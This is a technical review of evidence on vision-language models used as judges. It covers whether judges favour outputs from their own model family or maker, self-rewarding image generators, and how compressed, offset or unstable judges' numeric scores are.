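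Some judges also favour models from other families. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, and InternVL favoured LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. Koyama and colleagues can't explain the preferences involving GPT-4o, because its developer hasn't disclosed its design or training data. Knowing which company made a model is therefore not enough to predict which judges will favour it.

### What do newer multimodal judges do?

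None of the twelve models is current, and one-sentence captions are a narrow task. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal judges, reports that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores. This finding is based on average scores for three models' responses, which don't by themselves show whether the judges favoured their own responses or those responses were better.

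*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compares scores from model judges with scores from people. GPT-4o scored GPT-5's responses 0.85 points higher than people did, the most it overscored any model, while it scored open-weight models accurately or too strictly. This looks like family preference, since a generally lenient judge would have scored every model too high. The second judge, Gemini 3, did score every model too high, by 0.36 to 1.08 points, so overscoring its own family would be weak evidence of preference without a comparison to the other models.

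*MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test of how well models understand South Asian memes, concludes that its judges did not favour their own families. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of nine models correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, scored Qwen3-VL-8B at 3.27, below the human average of 3.80 and Gemini's 3.38.

Qwen3-32B graded models from every family strictly, but this does not rule out self-preference, because it could still have been less strict with Qwen models. It gave the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B 2.93 points, which equals the human average and is 0.31 more than Gemini gave. A high rank correlation does not rule out self-preference either, because a small bonus for one family might not change the order of the models.

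*VoxMem* (2026), a test of audio models, found that a Gemini judge slightly favoured Gemini models relative to another judge, GPT-5.6-Luna. The two judges marked the same 11,978 answers and agreed on 97.95% of them. The Gemini judge scored Gemini models 0.13 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6-Luna did, but it scored all other models 1.00 points lower, which gave Gemini models a relative advantage of 0.88 points (the figures are rounded). With only two judges, the test can't show whether the Gemini judge favoured Gemini models or GPT-5.6-Luna disfavoured them.

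### Text-only judges: human labels, regression and a dissent

All the results in this part come from judges that read only text. They may not carry over to judges that look at images.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate the answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings warranted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but a gap that size can change the order of two strong models.

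*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by comparing judges' verdicts with those of both people and unrelated judges, on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest bias was GPT-5's towards an early version of GPT-4. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured those of that version of GPT-4 by 7.0, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. On average, the effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and smallest for safety (1.7), so judges seem to favour their own family most when the criterion is most open to interpretation.

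Frontier models from 2026 also favour their own family. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether responses to prompts about risks to children were acceptable. The models' failure rates under each judge showed no strong sign of favouritism. However, a regression on 7,489 decisions, with terms for each judge and each responding model, found that the log-odds of calling a response unacceptable were 0.35 lower when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. If an unrelated judge would reject a response 30% of the time, a related judge would reject it about 23% of the time.

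Other estimates from late 2026 also suggest favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed their own 1.22 positions higher on average than the comparison judges did. The figure for answers from the judge's family was 1.27, but it includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't isolate favouritism towards other models in the family. In *Re-Search* (2026), which scores models on a questioning game, each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, though the Qwen judge still ranked its own family last.

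#### Does poor judgement explain some of this?

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that small models favour their own answers far more than large models do. When each model's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference judges chose them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 2.1 points.

Much of that difference probably reflects poor judgement. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time but it picks winners at random when judging, it will show an excess of 45 percentage points with no preference for itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but their measure doesn't separate bias from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

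Awuni and colleagues' results have a milder form of the same problem. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of wins, 7.6 points more than the 42.1% they got from the other judges. A judge choosing at random would give them 50%, a lift of 7.9 points, so random choice could account for all of Yi's lift. It can't account for all of Gemma's, because Gemma's judge gave its relatives' answers 54.3% of wins. When Awuni and colleagues added human labels to the analysis, the family effect stayed about the same (0.382 instead of 0.370 in log-odds). But this doesn't fit a separate slope for each judge, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression does.

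#### A study that finds no own-model premium

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. Earlier work had shown that models prefer model-written text much more often than people do. Żatuchin asked whether they prefer their *own* text even more, using a statistical model with a term for each author, a term for each judge and a term for judging one's own text.

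The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points overall, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The test would have detected a 5-point effect 97% of the time. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, didn't favour each other's text either, but two models are too few to rule out family preference. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

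Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The analysis uses public data. Its conclusion is narrow because all five models date from 2024 or earlier and never had to choose between their own text and another model's. An effect of 3 or 4 points, like the one Awuni and colleagues found for Llama, would be consistent with both studies.

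Other text-only results are also mixed. Żatuchin cites Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Someone choosing a judge therefore can't assume the direction of its bias without testing it.

The shared preference also limits Philautia-Eval. If all twelve captioning models favour a style that people dislike, comparing the models with each other won't reveal the mismatch.

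### Why would a judge favour text like its own?

One explanation is *familiarity*. A model writes by choosing words it assigns a high probability, so as a judge it will usually also assign a high probability to text from itself or a similar model. If judges give higher scores to more probable text, they will favour such text even without recognising its author. Koyama and colleagues expected this to hold for captions.

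The best evidence that familiarity explains the preference comes from Awuni and colleagues' text-only judges. These judges gave each token in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adding token probability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers may also be more probable, and a third factor could make related text both more probable and more highly rated.

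Shared training data would explain why LLaVA-1.5 favours its successors. This is compatible with the familiarity explanation, since models that learn from the same text will find similar things probable. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different text models on the same data, and both then favoured themselves less, which makes sense if the training made the two write more alike.

A third possibility is that a judge recognises its own style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style evidently matters, but a judge can prefer a style without recognising it as its own. Awuni and colleagues' judges favoured answers from related models even though they never saw their own answers, and Żatuchin cites two studies that found that models do not consistently recognise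 their own text.

A judge may also score answers by the standards it follows in its own writing. Chen and colleagues noticed in 2024 that GPT-4V stressed privacy in its own answers and gave higher scores to answers that did the same.

Multimodal judges may also favour their own model's text because they repeat its mistakes in perceiving the image, a possibility that text-only studies can't test. If Gemini mistakes someone in a photograph for a beekeeper when it writes a caption, it may well make the same mistake when it judges the caption, and so give it a high score even if it has no preference for its own wording.

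These explanations have different consequences for training. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for that model's family doesn't affect the advantages. If the judge prefers familiar wording, some rollouts will fit that preference better than others, and the model can learn to write more like the judge. It is worse if the model and the judge make the same perceptual mistake, because the judge would then reward a caption for describing something that isn't there.

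One could test whether a judge's preference comes from familiar wording or from a mistake about the image by having a second model reword each caption without changing what it says. The preference should shrink if the wording caused it and remain if the mistake did.

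## Do judges favour images from their own maker?

The few available comparisons don't show judges favouring images from the company that made them. In the clearest one, the judges slightly favoured other companies' images. But these tests are small, and none compares the judges' scores for each company's images with human ratings. In related work, a single model generates images and is trained on the rewards it assigns to them. Its images improve on outside measures, but nobody seems to have tested whether the model also learns to produce images that suit quirks in its own judgement.

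### Why might images differ from captions?

The self-preference that Koyama and colleagues found in captions may arise because a model assigns higher probability to its own wording. This explanation doesn't carry over easily to images, because a typical judge takes a picture as input and computes probabilities only for the words of its reply. A company's image generator may also be a separate model from its judge, with different training.

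Favouritism could still arise in other ways. A company may train its judge and its generator on the same pictures, which could bias the judge towards the generator's style. If the two models share a component for reading images, they may also miss the same faults, such as a sixth finger. Naming the generator could also affect scores. Żatuchin cites a study of text judges in which merely labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score. A request to judge images should therefore not reveal which generator made them.

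### Do GPT-5 and Gemini favour their makers' images?

*VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on 1,241 tasks. Each task supplies pictures of people or objects to include, plus visual instructions such as boxes for their positions or arrows for the light. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every result from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The generators included two from OpenAI (GPT-Image-1 and 1.5) and two from Google (Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro), so each judge scored images from both its own maker and a rival. Qwen3-VL-32B, made by Alibaba, later scored the same images.

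| Judge | OpenAI's two generators, average | Google's two generators, average | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.52 | 7.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.63 | 6.93 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.90 | 8.16 | 0.74 |

Subtracting GPT-5's figure for the lead from Gemini's removes any real difference in quality, along with any general leniency:

0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35

OpenAI's images lead Google's by more when Gemini is the judge than when GPT-5 is. If both judges favoured their own makers, the lead would be larger under GPT-5 and the result would be negative. Gemini scored six of the eight generators in the study higher than GPT-5 did, and the two exceptions were Google's.

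However, the calculation can't separate favouritism from other differences in taste. Let f₁ be the bonus GPT-5 gives OpenAI's images, f₂ the bonus Gemini gives Google's, and t any other difference in taste that makes Gemini prefer OpenAI's images more than GPT-5 does. Then:

0.35 = t − (f₁ + f₂)

If t is zero, the two bonuses add up to −0.35, so at least one judge penalises its own maker's images. If t is 0.55, each judge could be adding 0.10 points to its own maker's images.

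Scores on the separate criteria suggest that taste does affect the judges' ratings. For leftover boxes and arrows, which are easy to check, OpenAI's lead is 2.86 points under both judges. For the coherence of the scene, the lead is 0.43 under GPT-5 and 1.27 under Gemini, and for visual quality it is 0.15 and 0.61. Human raters also agreed with each other least on these last two criteria.

Qwen3-VL spreads its scores more widely, so although OpenAI's lead under it (0.74) is close to the lead under Gemini, this is weak evidence that GPT-5 is the unusual judge. As a share of the gap between each judge's highest- and lowest-scoring generators, the lead is 9% under GPT-5, 16% under Qwen3-VL and 20% under Gemini. On this measure, both GPT-5 and Gemini are slightly harder on their own makers than Qwen3-VL is.

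Qwen3-VL doesn't seem to favour images from its own maker, Alibaba, either. It scored Alibaba's two Qwen-Image generators 0.50 points lower than two other open generators, FLUX.1 Kontext and DreamOmni2. The gap was 0.17 points when GPT-5 was the judge and 0.21 when Gemini was. Qwen3-VL's scores are more spread out, but that explains only part of the difference.

With 1,241 tasks per generator, the particular choice of tasks should have little effect on the results. The main weakness is that each company is represented by only two generators and one judge, none of them current. Oshima and colleagues collected human ratings for 168 of the images, and the judges' average scores correlated with them at 0.73 to 0.78, but such correlations don't rule out a small bonus for one company's images. Splitting the human ratings by company would be a more direct check, although there are only about 20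 rated images per generator.

An earlier benchmark, *MultiBanana* (Oshima, Miyake and colleagues, 2025), also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to judge images from both OpenAI and Google, and its main results average the two judges' scores. If each judge added 0.4 points for its own maker, the averaged scores of OpenAI and Google would both rise by 0.2, giving them an advantage over every other developer but not over each other.

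### A jury on edited photographs

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used image editors from four companies and two older software libraries to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs taken from cars. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each saw the original beside the edit, and accepted the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

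The researchers found no sign that judges favoured their own company's editor, and they describe Gemini as self-critical. It accepted 65% of Google's rain edits, for example, while the three judges together accepted 87%. But Gemini was strict with every editor:

| Editor | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by GPT-4o and Claude, average | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 85.0% | 99.7% | 14.7 |
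| Gemini (Google) | 74.4% | 98.1% | 23.7 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 97.5% | 35.0 |
| Flux Kontext (Black Forest Labs) | 38.1% | 74.8% | 36.7 |

Relative to the other judges, Gemini was stricter on Google's edits than on Alibaba's, but more lenient on them than on OpenAI's. This doesn't look like a bias against its own maker, but it isn't good evidence of favouritism either, because GPT-4o and Claude accepted nearly all the edits from three of the editors and so barely distinguished between those editors.

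The evidence on GPT-4o is weaker still, because the published figures conflict. Ruck and colleagues report that GPT-4o accepted 86% of OpenAI's edits on average, about the same as the whole jury. But the table gives an average of 97.5% for GPT-4o and Claude together, so Claude would have had to accept an impossible 109%. The table is probably right, because it agrees with the judges' overall acceptance rates. In that case, GPT-4o accepted at least 95% of OpenAI's edits, a rate so high that favouritism would be hard to detect. The study had no human raters.

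### When a model rewards its own images

Unified multimodal models can both generate images and answer questions about them, so such a model can judge its own images during training. Researchers have tried this because these models are often better at spotting an error in an image than at avoiding it when they generate one.

Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, applied the idea mainly to BAGEL, an open unified model. Their method has four steps:

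1. BAGEL generates pictures from a set of prompts.
2. A separate program marks regions of each picture, and BAGEL checks which objects they contain.
3. BAGEL's understanding part, which stays fixed throughout, scores the layout of the whole picture and the quality and relevance of each region, all from −1 to 1.
4. The generating part trains on the same pictures, with the scores setting how strongly it learns from each region.

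If α is the layout score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and R is a region's score, the region's weight in training is:

weight = α × R + 0.5

For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", BAGEL gave one picture full marks for layout, 0.95 for the horse, 0.50 for the microwave and 0 for the floor. The weights for the horse, microwave and floor are therefore 1.45, 1.00 and 0.50. In the same picture, a region scored −0.9 would have a weight of −0.4, and training would push the model away from drawing it that way.

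On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, BAGEL's score rose from 82.2 to 86.6. When the model reasoned in writing before drawing, its score rose from 84.5 to 88.4. (The paper's abstract mixes the two settings, giving a rise from 82.2 to 88.4.) The evaluator was Qwen2.5-VL, another multimodal model. Without reasoning, older specialised metrics showed smaller gains, of 1.3 to 3.3 points per category. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older metrics, which they say handle complex prompts poorly. Another possible reason is that two multimodal judges share preferences that the older metrics lack.

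Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the rewards. On a harder reasoning test, training with rewards raised BAGEL's score from 43.8 to 46.8, but training on its own images without rewards raised it to 45.4.

#### Can the model read the prompt back?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, don't ask the model for a score. Their method, Self-SpectraReward, shows BAGEL's understanding part a generated picture and computes how probable the original prompt is, one token at a time:

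reward = average of log p(next prompt token | picture, earlier prompt tokens)

If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows five, the probability of "two" falls, and so does the reward. Some words are easier to predict than others whatever the picture shows, but this hardly matters in training because every picture in a group has the same prompt.

The researchers also trained BAGEL using the same formula but other models to read the pictures. The table compares the results on GenEval and on short and long prompts from TIIF-Bench. GenEval uses object detectors to check counts, colours and positions, while GPT-4.1 scored the TIIF-Bench results.

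| Model that supplies the reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

BAGEL's own reward worked about as well as the best outside one. The average score of OmniGen2, another unified model, over four tests rose from 79.7 to 83.7 when Qwen3-VL-30B provided the reward, and to 84.9 when OmniGen2's own much smaller understanding part provided it.

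Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, trained a third unified model, X-Omni, with GRPO and a nearly identical reward. Their reward is the geometric mean of the prompt's token probabilities, which ranks pictures in the same order as the tokens' average log probability. X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

The GenEval gains are good evidence that a model can really improve by training on its own judgements, because GenEval's object detectors don't share a multimodal judge's preferences. But GenEval covers only simple, checkable properties, so it wouldn't detect, for example, a drift towards a style of lighting that BAGEL rates highly and people dislike.

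Huang, Zhang and colleagues think BAGEL's own reward works well because its understanding and generation parts share components and training data, so the reward suits the kind of pictures the model draws. This overlap could also hide errors, as with captions. If the prompt asks for a red car, BAGEL draws an orange one, and its understanding part takes the orange for red, training reinforces the mistake.

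### How could one detect self-favouring?

Training against any judge can teach a model that judge's quirks, so the judge's scores for its pictures may rise more than other people's ratings do. A model that scores higher on its own reward after training is therefore not necessarily favouring itself. A fair test has to compare the model's own reward with an outside reward, and check both against human raters or an unrelated judge.

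Suppose BAGEL trains once with its own reward and once with an outside judge's. After the first run, its pictures improve by 12 points according to BAGEL and by 8 according to people, an excess of 4. After the second, they improve by 11 points according to the outside judge and by 8 according to people, an excess of 3. Only the 1-point difference between the two excesses could be self-favouring, assuming that the judges are about equally good and score on comparable scales.

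Existing studies contain parts of this test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained the same generator with its own reward and with outside ones, as did Jin and colleagues. In Jin and colleagues' study, BAGEL reached 88.4 on T2I-CompBench when trained with its own scores and 88.0 when trained with those of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. BAGEL's scores also correlated better with the final evaluator's than the outside scores did (0.58 against 0.43), but that evaluator was another model, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well the scores agree with people's judgements.

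*MJ-Bench* (2024) is a precedent for the human part of the test. It trained six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on feedback from a different judge, and had people evaluate the resulting images. Stable Diffusion generates images but can't judge them, so none of the six versions was trained on its own judgements.

No study appears to have traced a judge's preference for its own images, or for its maker's, into the outputs of a model trained on the judge's rewards. An equal bonus for every picture from one generator would cancel in GRPO, but it could still distort preference pairs that compare different companies' images. The favoured company's images would win too often, and a model trained on those pairs would learn to imitate them.

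## How reliable are the numbers a judge gives?

A judge's scores rank candidates more reliably than they measure how good each one is. In one large test, three multimodal judges matched a person's score out of five only about a third of the time. In another, a recent Gemini model's ratings changed by more than a point out of ten, on average, when researchers sent it the same request twice.

### Four faults

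Suppose people rate four pictures at 2.0, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.6 out of 5. The table shows how four judges, each with a single fault, might score them. The unstable judge rates every picture twice.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Compression | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Constant offset | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Instability, first request | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
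| Instability, second request | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Coarse steps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Compression narrows the range of scores from 2.6 points to 0.8 but keeps their order. An offset adds the same amount to every score, here 0.4 points, so it matters only when someone mixes scores from several judges or applies a fixed pass mark. Instability changes the order between requests, so C scores higher than B on the first request and lower on the second. Coarse scoring steps give B and C the same score, although people see a difference between them.

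Compressing scores into a narrow range does more harm when the judge has other faults. If it can also write only whole numbers, it might give four pictures 3, 4, 4 and 4, which ties three of them. If its scores vary from one run to the next, that variation also matters more when the range is narrow. Stretching the scores back to the full range doesn't help, because it increases the variation by the same factor as the differences between pictures.

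### Three judges score 5,717 answers

Divake Kumar and colleagues measured compression in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*. They used 5,717 answers from Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark of mixed image tasks. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. Three judges wrote an analysis of each answer, then scored it. LLaVA-Critic-7B is a trained judge, while Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general-purpose models.

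The judges gave exactly the human score for 32–34% of the answers and missed it by two points or more for 24–30%. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would have done about as well, matching 31% of the human scores and missing by two points or more on 24%. That judge couldn't rank the answers, whereas the real judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.30 (Phi-4), 0.40 (LLaVA-Critic) and 0.46 (Gemini). These correlations are modest, so "can rank" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the judges' ability.

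The next table gives each judge's average score for the answers at each level of human score.

| Human score | Number of answers | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 707 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 1,314 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

All three judges score the worst answers too high and the best ones too low. Phi-4 gives the worst answers almost a 3 on average and the best ones a 4, so its averages span about one point of the scale, while the person's scores span four. Checking only a judge's overall average would miss this, because the errors at the two ends nearly cancel. Phi-4's average is 0.08 points too high, and Gemini's is 0.05 too low.

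The averages make Phi-4 and Gemini look more alike than they are. Phi-4 clusters its scores around 4, which makes up about half of them and is its most common score even for answers the person gave a 1. Gemini gives a 1 or a 5 to 62% of the answers, compared with 34% for the person. Its average for the worst answers is too high mainly because it badly misjudges some of them. It gives 62% of these answers a 1 but 11% a 5.

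### What range of human scores is plausible?

Kumar and colleagues also measured how precisely a judge's response predicts the human score. They used conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a range. The simplest version uses answers that people have already scored to find the distance from the human score within which 90% of the predictions fall. If that distance is 1.4 points, a new prediction of 3.2 becomes a range from 1.8 to 4.6. As long as the new answers resemble the old ones, about 90% of such ranges will contain the human score. This holds even for a bad judge, but its ranges are wider.

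Kumar and colleagues preferred a version that starts from the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 and learns which patterns call for a wider range. The widest possible range on this scale is 4 points, and the average widths were 2.85 for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4.

These ranges give little information about an individual answer. The judges' ranges contained 89–90% of the human scores, but always predicting "between 2 and 5" without using a judge would have contained 89%. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the judges' ranges to whole scores, more than two thirds of them covered the entire scale.

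The 90% figure is also an average over all answers. When the person gave an answer a 1, only 53% of LLaVA-Critic's unadjusted ranges included that score. The method is therefore least dependable for bad answers, which are the most important ones to filter out.

#### The ranking-scoring gap

To compare how well a judge ranks with how well it scores, Kumar and colleagues define a ranking-scoring gap. With ρ for the correlation with human scores and w for the average width:

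gap = |ρ| − (1 − w/4)

The part in brackets is 1 when the ranges have no width and 0 when they cover the whole scale. For Gemini on all the answers:

gap = 0.459 − (1 − 2.85/4) = 0.459 − 0.288 ≈ 0.17

A positive gap means that the judge ranks better than its wide ranges would suggest. Readers need ρ and w as well as the gap to assess a judge's quality, because a perfect judge (1 − 1) and a useless one (0 − 0) both have a gap of zero.

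The gap varies by task. LLaVA-Critic's correlation was highest on questions about charts, at 0.507, yet its ranges there were 3.08 points wide. On questions about Wikipedia images, the correlation was 0.164 and the ranges were 2.38 points wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge can order answers about charts but can't place them on the scale. The spread of the human scores may be a simpler explanation. Answers about charts are often plainly right or wrong, which would spread those scores across the whole scale. A wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get and also widens the ranges, even if the judge is no worse at scoring charts than anything else.

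### How much of the compression comes from the human scores?

Noisy human scores can make a perfect judge's scores look compressed, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 answers deserve a 1 and 200 deserve a 2, but the annotator mistakenly gives a 2 to 20 of the first group and a 1 to 40 of the second. The 120 answers the annotator scored 1 deserve 1.33 on average, so a judge that scores every answer correctly appears to overscore them by 0.33 points.

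If we group the answers by Gemini's score instead of the person's, Gemini looks too extreme. People gave an average of 2.4 to the answers Gemini scored 1, and 4.0 to those it scored 5.

The slope is a useful measure here. It is the number of points by which a judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one, and it depends on two things:

slope = correlation × (spread of the judge's scores / spread of the human scores)

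The slope calculated from the published figures is 0.26 for Phi-4, 0.38 for LLaVA-Critic and 0.58 for Gemini. Phi-4's slope is low because its scores correlate weakly with the human scores and have only 0.84 times their spread. Gemini's scores have 1.27 times the human spread, so its slope is below 1 only because the correlation is 0.459. Inconsistency in both Gemini's and the annotator's scores lowers that correlation, and a single human score per answer isn't enough to separate the two effects.

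One way to estimate the annotator's share is to compare people with each other, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did for essays that two people had rated on six traits. The human raters' slopes ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across traits, while the judges' ranged from 0.14 to 0.54. The comparison favors the judges, because their target was the combined label of both raters, which is less noisy than one rater's score. If scores for answers about images are about as noisy as scores for essays, that noise could explain Gemini's slope of 0.58 without any compression by the judge, but Phi-4's 0.26 is too low for noise alone to explain.

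Compression also appears where the labels seem to be good. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and models trained for the task scored cases on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. The trained models' average predictions stayed close to the true scores, which would be unlikely if the labels were very noisy. GPT-5 tended to score 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. It did use the top of the scale, but it gave 26 of its 5s to cases that deserved a 4.

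However, a judge can agree much more closely with labels averaged over several people. In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each generated or edited image, and the judge was again Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its rank correlation with the average of two raters was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.68 between one rater and the average of the other two. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the same model's rank correlation with a single annotator was 0.45. The tasks also differed, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

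#### The caption data

Kumar and colleagues draw their own evidence on label quality from Polaris, a set of 8,726 captions, each with the averaged scores of at least three people. LLaVA-Critic matched the human score for 80.9% of them, and its ranges were 0.68 points wide, 4.5 times narrower than on the mixed tasks. The researchers attribute these results to the cleaner labels and the well-defined task.

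Another likely reason for the narrow ranges is that a large share of the captions are bad. LLaVA-Critic was right about 99.6% of the captions with the lowest label but at most 64.2% of those at any other level. Its overall accuracy was 80.9%, so at least 47% of the captions must have had the lowest label. Ranges will be narrow when about half the items share one easily recognised score. The judge was much worse at finer distinctions, and gave a 1 to 74% of the captions that people had rated 2.

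Clean labels aren't enough on their own either. When Phi-4 scored 924 of the same captions, its ranges were 3.60 points, wider than on the mixed tasks. A better test would be to have several people rescore the original 5,717 answers and see how much the ranges narrow when only the labels change.

### Is one judge just stricter than another?

A difference in strictness between judges is the least harmful of the four faults if it is the same for every candidate. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a nearly uniform difference. A second judge rescored all 3,110 images and gave an average of 1.449, compared with the first judge's 1.150. The two judges gave identical scores to only 67% of the images, but they ranked the versions of the image generator in the same order. The paper calls the shift uniform, but the improvements it measured were about a sixth smaller under the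 second judge. A constant shift would not have changed the improvements, so the second judge must also compress score differences slightly.

Offsets can also differ by criterion. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and found that Gemini scored images 0.07 lower than people did for fit to the prompt and 0.05 lower for coherence, but 0.06 higher for freedom from visual flaws such as garbled text. The overall offset was −0.02 because these differences partly cancel. Subtracting it would not correct Gemini's high scores for freedom from visual flaws.

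Changing the endpoints of the scale can shift a judge's scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a study of text judges, kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the score range. After rescaling to 0–100, scores given on a range from 0.3 to 0.7 were 1.3 to 9.1 points lower than the baseline on all six benchmarks. If two teams use the same judge with different scales, rescaling alone therefore can't make their results comparable.

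### What happens when one asks again?

Huang and colleagues had judges rate edited photographs from 1 to 10 on how well each edit followed the instruction, its quality, and how well it preserved the rest of the picture. To measure instability, they repeated requests unchanged and also had the judges rate copies re-saved as high-quality JPEG files, which makes no visible difference. The table shows the average change in a rating, in points, as a range over the three aspects. These figures are deliberately low estimates, so the true averages are probably a little higher.

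| Judge | Identical request | Re-saved image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3–1.5 | 1.5–1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.6–0.8 |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If Gemini's errors are independent, averaging n ratings divides the variation by √n. It would then take about 49 ratings per image to reduce Gemini's typical change from 1.4 points to 0.2, which Kimi achieves with one rating.

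Gemini was nevertheless the steadiest of the five when it compared two edits and the researchers swapped their order. This may be because it scores more harshly in some replies than in others. That would affect edits rated in separate replies, but two edits compared in the same reply would face the same standard. By contrast, Qwen3.5-Plus's ratings hardly change, but swapping the order of the edits reversed most of its comparisons. A test of a judge's ratings therefore can't replace a test of its comparisons, or vice versa.

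Brightening an image, however, changed Gemini's ratings by only about 0.8 points on average, less than repeating the same request did. A visible alteration shouldn't make a judge more consistent, so Gemini's noise must have differed between batches of requests, perhaps because the hosted model changed or the service ran it differently. The 1.3–1.5 points is therefore not a fixed property of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and anyone who relies on such a service should repeat the measurement from time to time.

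#### A steady answer to one exact question

Repeating an identical request can make a judge look steadier than it is, because its ratings may still shift with irrelevant details. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a vision-language model rated street scenes on twelve qualities. Repeated ratings of the same file differed by only 0.011 points on average. Saving the image at a slightly different JPEG quality changed the ratings by 0.52 points, and asking the twelve questions in another order changed them by 0.53. Those changes are more than 40% of the typical difference between two places.

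*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that vision-language judges were highly sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt but ordered images reliably (0.80 to 0.96 out of 1) once the prompt was fixed. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same wording.

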